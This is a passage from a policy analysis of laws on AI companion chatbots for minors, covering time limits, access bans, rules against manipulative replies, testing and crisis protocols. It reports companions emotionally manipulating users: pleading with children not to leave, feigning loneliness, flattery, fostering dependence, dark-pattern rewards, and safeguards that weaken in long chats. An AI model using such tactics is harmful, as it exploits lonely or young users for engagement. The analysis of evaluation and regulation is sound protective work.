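The children rated the matter-of-fact chatbot as less human-like (3.3 against 4.0 out of 5) and felt less close to it (2.8 against 3.6), but they did not find it significantly less helpful. Two-thirds of those who gave a clear answer preferred the warm version, while 14% preferred the matter-of-fact one. Even among parents, 53% chose the warm version for their children. The children who preferred the warm version had, on average, worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the matter-of-fact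 one. If only one operator adopted the matter-of-fact style, the children most at risk of dependence might move to a warmer app, which is a good reason to apply such a rule to every operator.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of disclosure, because the chatbot's tone changed along with the statement about feelings. The children also only read the conversations rather than taking part in them. Still, the experiment indirectly supports the bans on claims of emotion, at least for young teenagers, because those bans regulate what the character says about itself, which is closer than a banner to what Kim and colleagues varied. But the bans may be narrow. The warm chatbot never said outright that it could feel emotion. It told the student, "I hate that happened to you", and a court would have to decide whether that amounts to the same claim.

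## Time limits, notifications and bans on access

The mildest way to reduce the time a child spends with a companion is to remind her to take a break. Stricter rules stop the app from sending notifications to bring her back, cut off her use after a set time or ban her from using companions altogether. No trial seems to have tested any of these measures on companion users. The closest evidence is the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which adults who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely. But those adults had volunteered to stop completely, and few of them had used ChatGPT for company.

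### Break reminders and notifications

Until the end of 2026, California's SB 243 requires operators to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. In other states, reminders that the companion is an AI may also interrupt a long session. From July 2027, Adam's Law requires "usage reminders" for children but sets no frequency for them.

A reminder is easy to build. The app times the conversation, shows a message when the time is up and lets the user dismiss it. This can help someone who has lost track of time and would want to stop. It will probably do little for a 15-year-old who knows it is one in the morning and wants to keep talking.

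Adam's Law is stricter about notifications. Its final text, as posted on GovBuddy, requires operators to turn off push notifications for children by default, and only a parent with a linked account can turn them back on. Some of the apps that Rauh and colleagues examined gave users virtual currency for allowing notifications, an offer that a 14-year-old in California will no longer be able to accept without a parent.

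The rule mentions only push notifications, so an operator might send the same "I miss you" by email or text message. Some of these messages may fall under operators' separate duty to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from suggesting that a child needs to return frequently.

In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues assigned 237 people to different notification schedules for two weeks. People who received their notifications in three batches a day were in a better mood and felt more in control of their phones. People who received none got few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something. Most of what they feared missing presumably came from other people, whereas a companion's messages come from a company that wants the user back. Turning those messages off should prevent some sessions the app would have started,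 and the child should lose very little. But it won't affect a child who opens the app whenever she feels lonely.

### An hour a session and two hours a day

Adam's Law also limits a child by default to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day. The daily limit covers all the companion chatbots one operator controls, so switching to another character in the same app doesn't restart the count.

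A child could talk to a companion for 55 minutes each before school, after school and at bedtime, a total of 165 minutes a day, and most of the rules would never affect her.

| Rule | Effect on the child's day |
|---|---|
| Reminder after three hours of continuous use | None |
| Reminder after one hour of continuous use | None |
| One-hour session limit | None |
| Two-hour daily limit | Ends the bedtime session after 10 minutes |
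| Two-hour daily limit, when she has a second company's app | She can move the other 45 minutes there, with 75 minutes to spare |

Only the daily limit reduces her use, from 165 minutes to 120. By adding the second app, she could talk for up to four hours a day without breaking either company's limit. Each operator receives her age bracket from her phone, but not the time she has spent on other apps. Operators could share that information, but they would be exchanging records of a child's private habits. A limit set on the phone itself can cover several apps at once. Many phones already let parents set one, though Adam's Law doesn't require phones to have this feature.

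The session limit may be even weaker than it looks, because the law doesn't define a session or set a minimum break between sessions. An operator could argue that a child who closes the app after an hour and immediately reopens it has begun a new session. The session limit would then interrupt her only once before the daily limit stopped her an hour later. The session limit would have more effect if the operator made her wait half an hour before starting again.

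Parents can raise or lower each limit, and they can block a child under 16 from the app completely. Operators must promote these controls to parents and may not design them with dark patterns. If a child's account isn't linked to a parent's, the default limits stay in place. This protects children whose parents take no interest in the app, but a 17-year-old with a good reason to talk for longer needs a parent's help.

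The legislature passed Adam's Law by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Padilla's office. The law's text gives no reason for setting the limits at one hour and two hours. No known threshold separates safe from harmful companion use, so the limits are a judgment about what seems excessive.

### What limits did to gaming

South Korea and China have tested compulsory limits on a much larger scale, with video games. In November 2011 South Korea barred children under 16 from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018) examined national surveys of teenagers from 2011 to 2015 in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents*. They found that daily internet use fell in the first year and then rose again,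 and that the ban had no meaningful effect on internet addiction or sleep.

Children could evade the ban by logging in with a parent's identity number or by playing on their phones, since it largely did not cover mobile games. South Korea abolished the ban at the start of 2022.

In 2019 China limited players under 18 to 90 minutes of gaming on most days. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) studied the rule's effect in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, using more than seven billion hours of play from over two billion accounts. Heavy gaming did not fall after the rule began, and an account was about 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in a given week as before.

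This result doesn't rule out an effect on children, because the researchers could not tell children's accounts from adults', and a fall among children might have been hidden by the much larger number of adult players. They also studied only part of the industry, and some companies may have ignored the rule. China has since introduced much stricter gaming limits, which the study doesn't cover. The study does show that a national time limit can leave overall heavy use unchanged, at least when enforcement is uneven.

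Children can get around time limits on companions, as they can with games, by borrowing an adult's account or opening another app. The limits might work better on companions because a child who switches loses a character that knows her, while a player can enjoy a similar game straight away. Adam's Law may reduce this advantage because it also turns off the companion's memory by default, and a character that forgets every conversation is easier to replace.

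### Timers and delays that people chose

Experiments with phone apps have had better results, mostly with adults who wanted to cut down. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave a random group a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Over 12 weeks, the tool reduced their use of social media and other tempting apps by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

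A short delay before an app opens can also reduce use. In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) followed 280 people who used an app that made them pause before opening others, such as Instagram, and then asked whether they still wanted to continue. They backed out 36% of the time. By the sixth week, they were trying to open those apps 37% less often than in the first. These people had installed the app themselves, and the field study had no comparison group, so some of them might have cut down anyway. In a follow-up experiment, the offer to back out reduced use more than the delay did.

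Delays inside a chatbot conversation seem less promising. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people do short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six deliberately awkward versions. One hid each reply behind a cover that users could lift for 15 seconds at a time, and another showed the reply only while they held down four keys. All six made the tasks slower and more laborious, though people felt more strongly that the writing was their own.

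Chen and Gero wanted to keep people involved in their writing, not to reduce chatbot use. They considered making users wait much longer for a reply but rejected the idea because the wait might feel punitive in a quick exchange. It could feel worse with a companion, because a lonely user who has just written something painful might take a two-minute silence as rejection. A pause when the app opens avoids this problem because the conversation hasn't started.

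The timer and delay studies suggest that limits work best for people who agree with them. A teenager who worries about her own use might welcome a pause and an easy way to back out, but one who resents the limit has the same reason to evade it as South Korean gamers had. For children who obey it, a daily limit should reduce use on the heaviest days, though their total screen time will fall less if they switch to another app. None of these studies shows whether companion users under such limits feel less lonely or see more of their friends.

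### Counting visits as well as minutes

A limit on minutes may also restrict the wrong aspect of use. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. They typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others typically used them several times a week. The correlation between frequency of use and self-reported dependence was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People whose use had grown a lot were also more likely to feel dependent. Session length did not clearly differ between the two groups.

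Milton and colleagues contrast this finding with the three-hour warnings in state companion laws and suggest that legislators consider frequency too. A teenager who opens a companion 30 times a day, for two minutes each time, uses it for only an hour. She would never see a timed reminder or reach either of California's limits, even if she couldn't get through a lesson without checking the app.

The survey is weak support for a new rule, as its authors accept. Many participants described dependence as using chatbots constantly, so frequent users may have called themselves dependent partly for that reason. Most were worried about relying on chatbots for schoolwork, decisions and computer code rather than about emotional dependence, and only five of the 74 used them for companionship. Even the dependent group mostly disagreed with statements such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI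 chatbots".

A cap on visits would be a crude response. It might encourage a child to stay longer in each conversation because coming back would use up another visit. An operator could instead add a short pause when a child reopens the app for the tenth time that day. Phone users have responded well to such pauses, and an operator could test one within weeks by showing it to a random half of its companion users.

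### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit them to two hours of chat a day, then lower the limit as the date approached. The company said it was working on other ways for teenagers to use the characters, such as making videos and stories. It also introduced a new system for estimating users' ages.

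No law required this change, but the company was facing several lawsuits from families, and a day earlier senators had introduced a federal bill to ban AI companions for minors. Child safety advocates praised the decision, though Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the age checks would work.

Those checks largely determine what such a ban achieves. Minors they miss may be less protected than before, because the operator treats them as adults and has no reason to limit their time or turn off their notifications. A year after the change, attorneys general counted 2.1 million American minors' accounts on Character.AI. Minors could still keep accounts for videos and stories, so the figure doesn't show that the ban failed. It leaves out minors who passed as adults.

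Teenagers who did lose access could switch to general chatbots, which many already used for company, or to hundreds of other companion apps. A ban by one company can sharply reduce the time children spend on its app, but some of that time may just move to apps with fewer safeguards. A law that covered every operator would leave fewer alternatives.

### The GUARD Act

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), which senators introduced the day before Character.AI's announcement, would require companies to bar everyone under 18 from AI companions. It makes no exception for parental consent, so a parent who thought a companion was helping an isolated 16-year-old could not allow it. Each violation would carry a civil penalty of up to $250,000. States could keep laws that protect users at least as well.

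The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. The bill has been on the Senate calendar since 11 May and does not appear to have had a floor vote by early December. In August another Senate committee advanced four competing child safety proposals, some of them about chatbots, as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless".

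The Judiciary Committee narrowed the GUARD Act so that it would require an account and an age check only for AI companions, rather than for every AI chatbot. The committee also dropped a rule that chatbots must repeat every 30 minutes that they are not human, though they would still have to say so at the start of each conversation.

The new definition of a companion covers a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or "emotional interaction", if it also meets either of two conditions. The first is that it responds with affection or takes part in conversations where the user discloses emotions. The second is that it has a persistent character and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

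The Senate bill to bar minors from using AI companions would clearly cover Replika and Character.AI. It might also cover ChatGPT when it consoles someone after a break-up. ChatGPT's operator could then bar minors or try to build a version that avoids emotional conversation. That version could still help with algebra, but it might change the subject when a pupil mentions being bullied. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language too broad.

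Some state laws come close to a ban. New York's 2026 law bans only certain features of companion chatbots, although Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) described it as prohibiting the chatbots for minors.

The case for excluding minors is strongest if companions harm children in ways that no time limit can prevent. A child can hear something dangerous in the first five minutes or become attached with half an hour of use a day. A ban also avoids having to decide how many minutes are safe. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that blanket bans repeat ineffective approaches from social media and cut children off from useful tools. She prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

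The disagreement is partly about who should bear the risk while the evidence is missing. Without a trial of companions on minors, neither side can show whether a typical 15-year-old would be better off without a companion. An unnecessary ban would do little harm to a five-year-old, who can't judge what a companion is and has little need of one, but it could do more harm to a 17-year-old who has nobody else to talk to. The GUARD Act treats both the same. California lets parents adjust the limits for a child of any age, but it requires operators to let parents block access only if the child is under 16.

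### When access ends suddenly

A ban poses an additional risk to children already attached to a companion. Before Character.AI closed its chats, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some young users might harm themselves when they lost access, and asked the state to issue a public service announcement. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that the company had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety and was gradually cutting chat hours.

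The professor's concern is plausible. Sewell Setzer III became despondent after his parents took away his phone, and his mother later saw this as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. Adults grieved when the Soulmate app shut down, and Replika users were distressed in 2023 when an update changed how their companions behaved. These accounts show that losing a companion can hurt badly, but they don't show how often it leads to self-harm. Most of the paid participants in Guingrich and Graziano's trial stopped using Replika afterwards, but they are a poor guide to how a teenager who has confided in one character for a year would react to losing it.

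Character.AI gave its users just under four weeks' notice. The GUARD Act would allow more time, taking effect 180 days after enactment, but it wouldn't require operators to warn users or reduce their hours during that period. On the day it took effect, operators would have to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved they were an adult. A lonely 60-year-old who had missed the announcement could find herself locked out of her companion until she completed an age check.

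Gradual withdrawal seems kinder than a sudden end, though no trial has compared the two. A legislature could require operators to give existing users notice, shorten their sessions over several weeks and let them save their conversations. It could still bar new users immediately, since a child who has never had a companion would not be losing one.

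## Limits on manipulative and relationship-building behaviour

The newest state laws restrict what a companion may say to a child. They try to distinguish a companion that helps a child rehearse an apology from one that tells her nobody else understands her, whereas a time limit treats both the same way. The restrictions take effect during 2027.

### What a companion may no longer tell a child

The final text of Adam's Law, on GovBuddy, lists 14 kinds of behaviour. New York's 2026 law, which the State Assembly and Senate both passed, lists 12 "unsafe" features. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) includes eight manipulative techniques in a longer list. The table compares the rules about the user's relationship with the AI companion and leaves out those on self-harm and sexual content.

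| Behaviour toward a child | California | New York | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraging her from leaving | Discouraging breaks, or suggesting she needs to return often | Not named, but the law bans emotional appeals | The same as California, plus feigned distress, loneliness or guilt when she wants to leave |
| Romance | Expressing or simulating romantic interest in her | Implying any personal relationship | Any romantic interaction |
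| Claiming feelings | Claiming to be sentient, conscious or capable of emotion | Suggesting that it is alive or has human emotions | Only the feigned distress above |
| A special bond | Claiming to understand her because of a unique relationship | Implying any personal relationship | Not named |
| Praise | Praise or flattery out of proportion to the context | Any flattery or sycophancy | Excessive praise |
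| Purchases | Presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship | Not named | The same as California |
| Secrecy | Encouraging her to hide her use or get around parental controls | Encouraging secrecy about the conversations | Encouraging her to withhold information from a parent or trusted adult |

New York also regulates ordinary friendliness. A companion may not give a child its personal opinion, even if she asks for it, or bring up her emotions unprompted. It may not use personal matters she mentioned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. If a child says on Monday that her dog has died, the companion can't ask on Tuesday how she is coping. This rule restricts what the companion uses, and the company can still store Monday's conversation, even though Governor Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be able to "keep" sensitive information about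 minors (The Express Tribune, *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children*, 2026).

Connecticut's eight techniques count only if they are "intended to extend interaction". The state would probably have to prove the operator's intent, but a company can produce a clingy character unintentionally, for example by training its model on replies that users rated highly. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation avoids this problem by also covering techniques that have a manipulative effect, regardless of intent.

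### One plea under different legal tests

Suppose a 14-year-old types that she has to go to bed, and her companion replies, "Please stay. I get so lonely when you leave."

California requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent such a reply, so the reply alone does not prove a violation. A prosecutor would have to show that the operator's precautions were inadequate, perhaps because the operator never tested how its characters respond to a goodbye. This standard suits a technology whose makers can't predict every sentence it produces. But nobody knows which measures are reasonable until a court decides, and an operator might defend itself by pointing to a filter that rarely works.

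New York bars operators from providing the unsafe features to a child at all. The law defines them as design features that produce the forbidden output "at any point" during an interaction. Under a literal reading, a single plea from the chatbot breaks the law, however careful the operator was. An operator could argue that a rare sentence is a malfunction, not a design feature, but no court has yet ruled on that argument.

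A third technique would prohibit a product because of what it could say. California's vetoed AB 1064 took this approach, and *Unpacking SB5* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, quotes similar wording for Connecticut. Under that wording, an operator could not offer a companion to minors if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" romantic interaction, among other things. The girl's companion would be illegal even if it had never done any of these things. DLA Piper concluded that this might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors, as AB 1064 might have.

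Tobey and colleagues later described Connecticut's law in the same way, but their wording appears to come from an earlier draft. The enacted law lets an operator offer a companion to minors if it has taken measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed behaviour. A summary by another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2026), matches the enacted text. The law is also narrower than Tobey and colleagues suggest, since it covers only chatbots that can sustain a relationship, not every chatbot that simulates conversation.

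Connecticut's test depends on standards for how a companion should say goodbye, which hardly exist yet. If most companions plead with users to stay, an operator might meet the industry standard as long as its characters plead no more than its rivals' do. A demanding standard from an independent body would make the law much stronger.

California's standard seems the most workable of these for teenagers, because it holds operators responsible for precautions they can take. Its strength will depend on which tests prosecutors and courts expect operators to run.

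### An experiment that varied a chatbot's warmth

The best evidence that a companion's manner affects attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking chatbot joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user.

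A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction in those numbers, called a steering vector, that corresponded to relationship-seeking. They adjusted the model by adding a multiple of this vector *v* to its internal state *h*, giving *h* + λ*v*. Setting λ to +1 made the chatbot very warm, −1 made it cold and formal, and 0 left it unchanged. Users can sometimes get a chatbot to ignore its written instructions, but they can't easily override this kind of change.

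Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a chatbot, from −1 to +1, and asked them to chat with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether each person discussed personal topics or politics, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier chats. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones.

| Outcome | Difference, warm minus cold |
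|---|---:|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2, not significant |
| Feeling understood by it (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Relying on it between sessions (0–100) | +2.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend and not a tool (0–100) | +14.5 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00, not significant |
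| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04, not significant |

People found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same month, people grew sadder about ending the conversations, and this sadness grew faster among users of the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

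About 23% of participants grew sadder about being separated from the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when they also discussed personal topics. These figures describe trends in people's ratings and are not diagnoses.

Over four weeks, warmth made no measurable difference to emotional health, and the confidence interval (−0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations) is consistent with at most a tiny effect. The trial supports the claim that relationship-seeking behaviour makes adults more attached, but not that it makes them unwell within a month.

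Attachment was strongest at a moderate warmth setting of +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. This is a problem for laws that forbid only "excessive" behaviour, because an operator that made a gushing character moderately warm might comply with California's rule on praise while increasing users' attachment. This is an inference, since the trial varied overall warmth, not just praise, but it favours rules against specific tactics over rules against excess. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, and found that newer models sought relationships more than older ones.

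People who discussed personal topics relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more than those who discussed politics, about three times the effect of warmth. A companion could therefore obey every rule about its manner and still encourage reliance just by being available to talk about a bad day. Giving the chatbot access to earlier chats mostly made no difference, although users clearly noticed it. This is better evidence on memory than the small interview study of CareCall, and it weakens the argument that switching memory off will prevent attachment.

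The trial gives slightly more direct support to the bans on claims of feeling. After a month, users of the warm versions were more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious (by 4.9 points), whereas a single conversation had no such effect. But the researchers changed humour, simulated emotion and personal interest together, so they can't tell which caused the change. They also tested no children, and their sessions were much shorter than a devoted user's.

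### Goodbyes, games and slot machines

Connecticut's rule on feigned distress addresses something companion apps already do. Nomi's plea when a researcher threatened to leave was one example. Rauh and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by De Freitas and two co-authors that observed manipulative goodbyes among the emotional cues in chatbot conversations.

At the end of Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. They had reported much more sadness about separation than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9 out of 100). If companion users are similar, a plea to stay when users say goodbye will often reach those who already find it hardest to leave.

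Rauh and colleagues' evaluation shows that much of the manipulation happens outside the conversation. One researcher followed a script through sign-up, free use and a paid subscription in each of the five apps, then returned after 4 hours and again after 25 hours. Two researchers independently marked the dark patterns in the free and paid stages. They found 87 cases in which an app misled the user or hid or delayed important information, and disagreed about only four. Linky had daily tasks and a game centre with slot machines, and its users received messages from what appeared to be other people.

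Most of the new prohibitions apply to what the character says, so they don't cover a slot machine in the app's menu. Adam's Law bans dark patterns only in the design of the safety features and controls it requires. The Connecticut wording that DLA Piper quotes would have banned unpredictable rewards, like a slot machine's, that are meant to maximise the time a child spends with the companion. The enacted law has no such clause, although it forbids "optimizing user engagement" in ways that disregard its other rules. Tobey and colleagues report that some other states restrict points and rewards.

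### How to test a companion

To enforce a rule about replies, a regulator needs a test that the operator can also run and that gives similar results each time. Reading a few transcripts isn't enough. Kirk and colleagues used a similar approach, giving 100 prompts to each of 100 models and having GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking, using a written guide. Each year's models scored about one point higher than the previous year's.

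A test of the rule on discouraging breaks could work as follows:

1. The tester writes 300 scenarios in which a child of a given age chats about homework, a quarrel or a favourite game and then tries to leave.
2. A second language model plays the child, so that each conversation can run for dozens of turns before the goodbye.
3. A scoring model marks each reply to the goodbye as acceptable or as a breach, using written examples of both.
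4. People check every reply that the scorer flagged and a sample of those it passed.
5. The tester compares the share of breaches with a limit set in advance.

None of the three statutes limits how often a companion may plead with users who say goodbye. If the limit were 1%, a test of 300 conversations would be barely enough, because a companion that pleaded 1% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing all 300 without pleading. Even a 1% rate would mean 1,000 pleas a day on an app where children say goodbye 100,000 times a day.

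The human check matters because the scorer also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, it will report about six breaches in 300 conversations with a companion that never pleads.

A scorer can usually tell whether a character claimed to be human, told a child to hide the app or asked for money to keep the relationship going. Excessive praise is much harder to judge. Suppose a 12-year-old shares a poem and the companion replies, "This is beautiful. You're a real poet." One scorer may consider this ordinary kindness, while another may think the poem is dull and the praise excessive. If scorers often disagree about the same replies, a limit on "excessive praise" means very little.

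A tester could check for excessive praise by showing the companion a good poem and a careless one from the same imaginary child, and measuring whether it praises both equally. This test fits California's wording, which forbids praise "disproportionate to the context", better than counting compliments does. Someone would still have to decide how large a difference is enough.

Other terms may be impossible to test from replies alone. Connecticut forbids outputs intended to foster "inappropriate emotional dependence". The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that the law doesn't define this phrase. Dependence develops in the user over weeks, and a simulated child can't become dependent. New York bans all flattery, so testers don't have to decide how much is too much, but they still have to distinguish flattery from deserved praise. Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology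 industry, complained of the law's "vague language", according to The Express Tribune.

### Behaviour that changes in long chats

A companion can pass a short test and fail in a long conversation, as the teddy bear Kumma did when its safeguards weakened. Suppose a companion breaks a rule in one of every 1,000 replies at first, but in one of every 100 after the twentieth reply. The chance that a conversation contains at least one breach depends heavily on its length:

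| Length of test conversation | Calculation | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---:|
| 20 replies | 1 − 0.999²⁰ | 2% |
| 50 replies | 1 − (0.999²⁰ × 0.99³⁰) | 27% |

The rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that replies are independent of each other, which real replies aren't. But the calculation shows why a regulator should specify the length of the test. An operator that tested conversations of 20 replies could honestly report that 98% were clean, while a child who chatted for an hour faced a much higher risk.

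Testers would need accounts with realistic histories as well as long conversations, because a companion with memory may behave differently in its sixth week with a user than on its first day. Users can also write their own characters, and a "jealous boyfriend" may plead with the user when the operator's standard character doesn't. An update to the underlying model can suddenly change how all of these characters behave.

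Testing with simulated children also has limits. A language model playing a 13-year-old may write more clearly than a real child and give up sooner. Testers could reduce this problem by basing their scenarios on chats that families have agreed to share, though those families may not be typical.

### Risk assessments and audits in California

Adam's Law requires operators that admit children to do some testing of this kind. From July 2027, these operators must complete a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must summarise how the operator evaluated each potential harm, which public benchmarks and research it consulted, and which outside experts helped. An operator that used only public benchmarks must explain why it ran no tests of its own. All these operators must then take measures that reasonably reduce the risks they found.

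The law's weak point is its definition of harm, which includes psychological or emotional harm only if it is "severe" and reasonably foreseeable in a reasonable child. An operator could decide that making a teenager moderately sadder about logging off is not severe harm, and leave attachment out of its assessment. It would still have to take reasonable measures against the 14 listed behaviours, but it might never measure their combined effect.

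An independent auditor later checks whether the operator has adopted and followed policies that comply with the law. The auditor's report must describe how the operator tested its safeguards. The operator publishes a high-level summary within 90 days and sends a more detailed one to the attorney general, who can demand the full report for cause but must keep it confidential. Parents will therefore learn roughly what the audit concluded, but they may not see detailed test results, such as how often the companion pleaded with children during testing.

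A companion needs an extra audit, between the regular ones, before any substantial change that the operator's own risk assessment shows will increase the risk to children. An operator that underestimates the risk can therefore avoid the extra audit.

The revenue exemption probably spares most dedicated companion apps an audit until 2032. Their operators must still carry out risk assessments, but until then no outside auditor will check them. As a cheaper alternative to audits, the state could publish a standard set of test conversations and require small operators to report their results.

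### What a violation could cost

California's penalties depend on the number of children affected. If an operator's failure to take reasonable measures affected 10,000 children, the maximum penalty for that violation would be $50 million if the failure was negligent and $150 million if it was intentional. A child who suffered actual harm from one of the listed behaviours could also sue, but neither she nor her parents could sue under the law over a missing risk assessment or audit.

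New York's maximum is harder to estimate because its law sets a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation without explaining how to count violations. Sending 10,000 forbidden replies could cost an operator $250 million if a court counted each reply as a violation, but only $25,000 if it counted the badly designed feature that produced them as a single violation. A court can also order the operator to surrender its profits from the violation and to destroy unlawfully obtained data, along with any algorithm trained on it. Such an order could be worse than the fine for a company whose main asset is its model.

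The New York attorney general can clarify some of the law's terms by regulation and add more features that simulate companionship to the list. Without such rules, a cautious operator may give minors a very bland chatbot or exclude them.

### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires safeguards for minors against sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence. The state has gone further than most in trying to explain its law in advance, and its attorney general's office published draft rules on 11 August 2026. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the draft required safeguards against fostering emotional dependence or isolation. It also let minors control whether a service retains information from earlier conversations, a choice that California mostly gives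 to parents.

The annual report may be the most useful part of Colorado's law. Operators must include any measurements the attorney general's office considers necessary to judge whether their safeguards work, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The statute doesn't specify those measurements, and the office hopes to settle the report's contents through the rules. It could ask every operator for the share of test conversations in which a companion pleaded with a child to stay, broken down by conversation length. Regulators could then compare companies, which they can't do if each one chooses its own test.

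Businesses objected to the timetable. The office issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, about two months before the law takes effect. It said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replied in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise isn't binding and that "egregious" is undefined. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules, or for a chance to correct violations before any penalty.

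The complaint about uncertainty is fair, especially for a small company that has never tested a chatbot on simulated children. But delaying every duty by a year seems excessive, because an operator needs only an afternoon to delete an instruction telling its chatbot to plead with departing users. Colorado could enforce the rules on deliberate tactics immediately and allow more time for the duties that require new tests.

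## Responding to suicide and self-harm

All twelve state companion laws require a crisis protocol, and Tobey and colleagues note that most of the laws bar operators from offering the product without one. Legislators wrote this requirement after families blamed chatbots for the deaths of teenagers. In a full protocol, the chatbot detects that a user may be suicidal, changes its reply, refers the user to a helpline and escalates if the danger continues. The operator may then tell a parent, keep a record and report to the public or the state.

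The table compares the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), California's SB 243 and Adam's Law, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and the Hawaii Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026). The provisions marked "children" come from Adam's Law and take effect on 1 July 2027.

| Step | New York | California | Oregon | Hawaii |
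|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Reasonable efforts | Evidence-based measurement | Evidence-based detection | Evidence-based measurement |
| Change the reply | "Address" what the user said | Prevent suicide and self-harm content | Prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm | Respond according to a protocol |
| Refer | A crisis service, such as the 988 helpline | A crisis service, such as a hotline or text line | 988, with a link, or a youth helpline for users under 25 | Reasonable efforts to refer to a crisis service |
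| Escalate | Not required | Children: a parent alert or a direct helpline connection if the threat is credible and imminent | Further intervention if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts | Not required |
| Tell a parent | Not required | Children: optional before serious self-harm, required afterwards if practicable | Not required | Not required |
| Keep the conversation | Not required | Children: three years in some cases | Not required | Not required |
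| Report | Not required | Yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 | Yearly on a public website | Yearly to the health department, from 2028 |

### Detecting danger and changing the reply

Operators can detect risk with a classifier, a program that scores how likely a message is to express suicidal thoughts. When a score passes a threshold, the app can show a helpline notice or hand the conversation to a more cautious model, as ChatGPT sometimes does. The classifier can mistake a song lyric for a statement of suicidal intent, or miss suicidal thoughts that a teenager only hints at. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that its classifier had sometimes underestimated how severe the content was. The company was still working on how to respond when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then starts another.

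New York's 2026 law may make it harder to detect suicide risk in children when the signs are spread across sessions. The New York State Senate's text bans using what a child confided in earlier sessions and makes no exception for safety. If a girl writes on Monday that she wants to die and on Thursday that she has given away her things, a detector that connected the two messages might break the law. California's limit on memory does have a safety exception.

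The states also differ on what the chatbot may say next. Oregon forbids only content that encourages suicide or self-harm. California's SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol to prevent "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" and to report how they prohibit responses "about" suicidal ideation. Read literally, SB 243 might require a chatbot to avoid the subject. That would be a mistake, and Oregon's wording is safer, because courses that train laypeople in suicide prevention teach them to ask about suicide directly.

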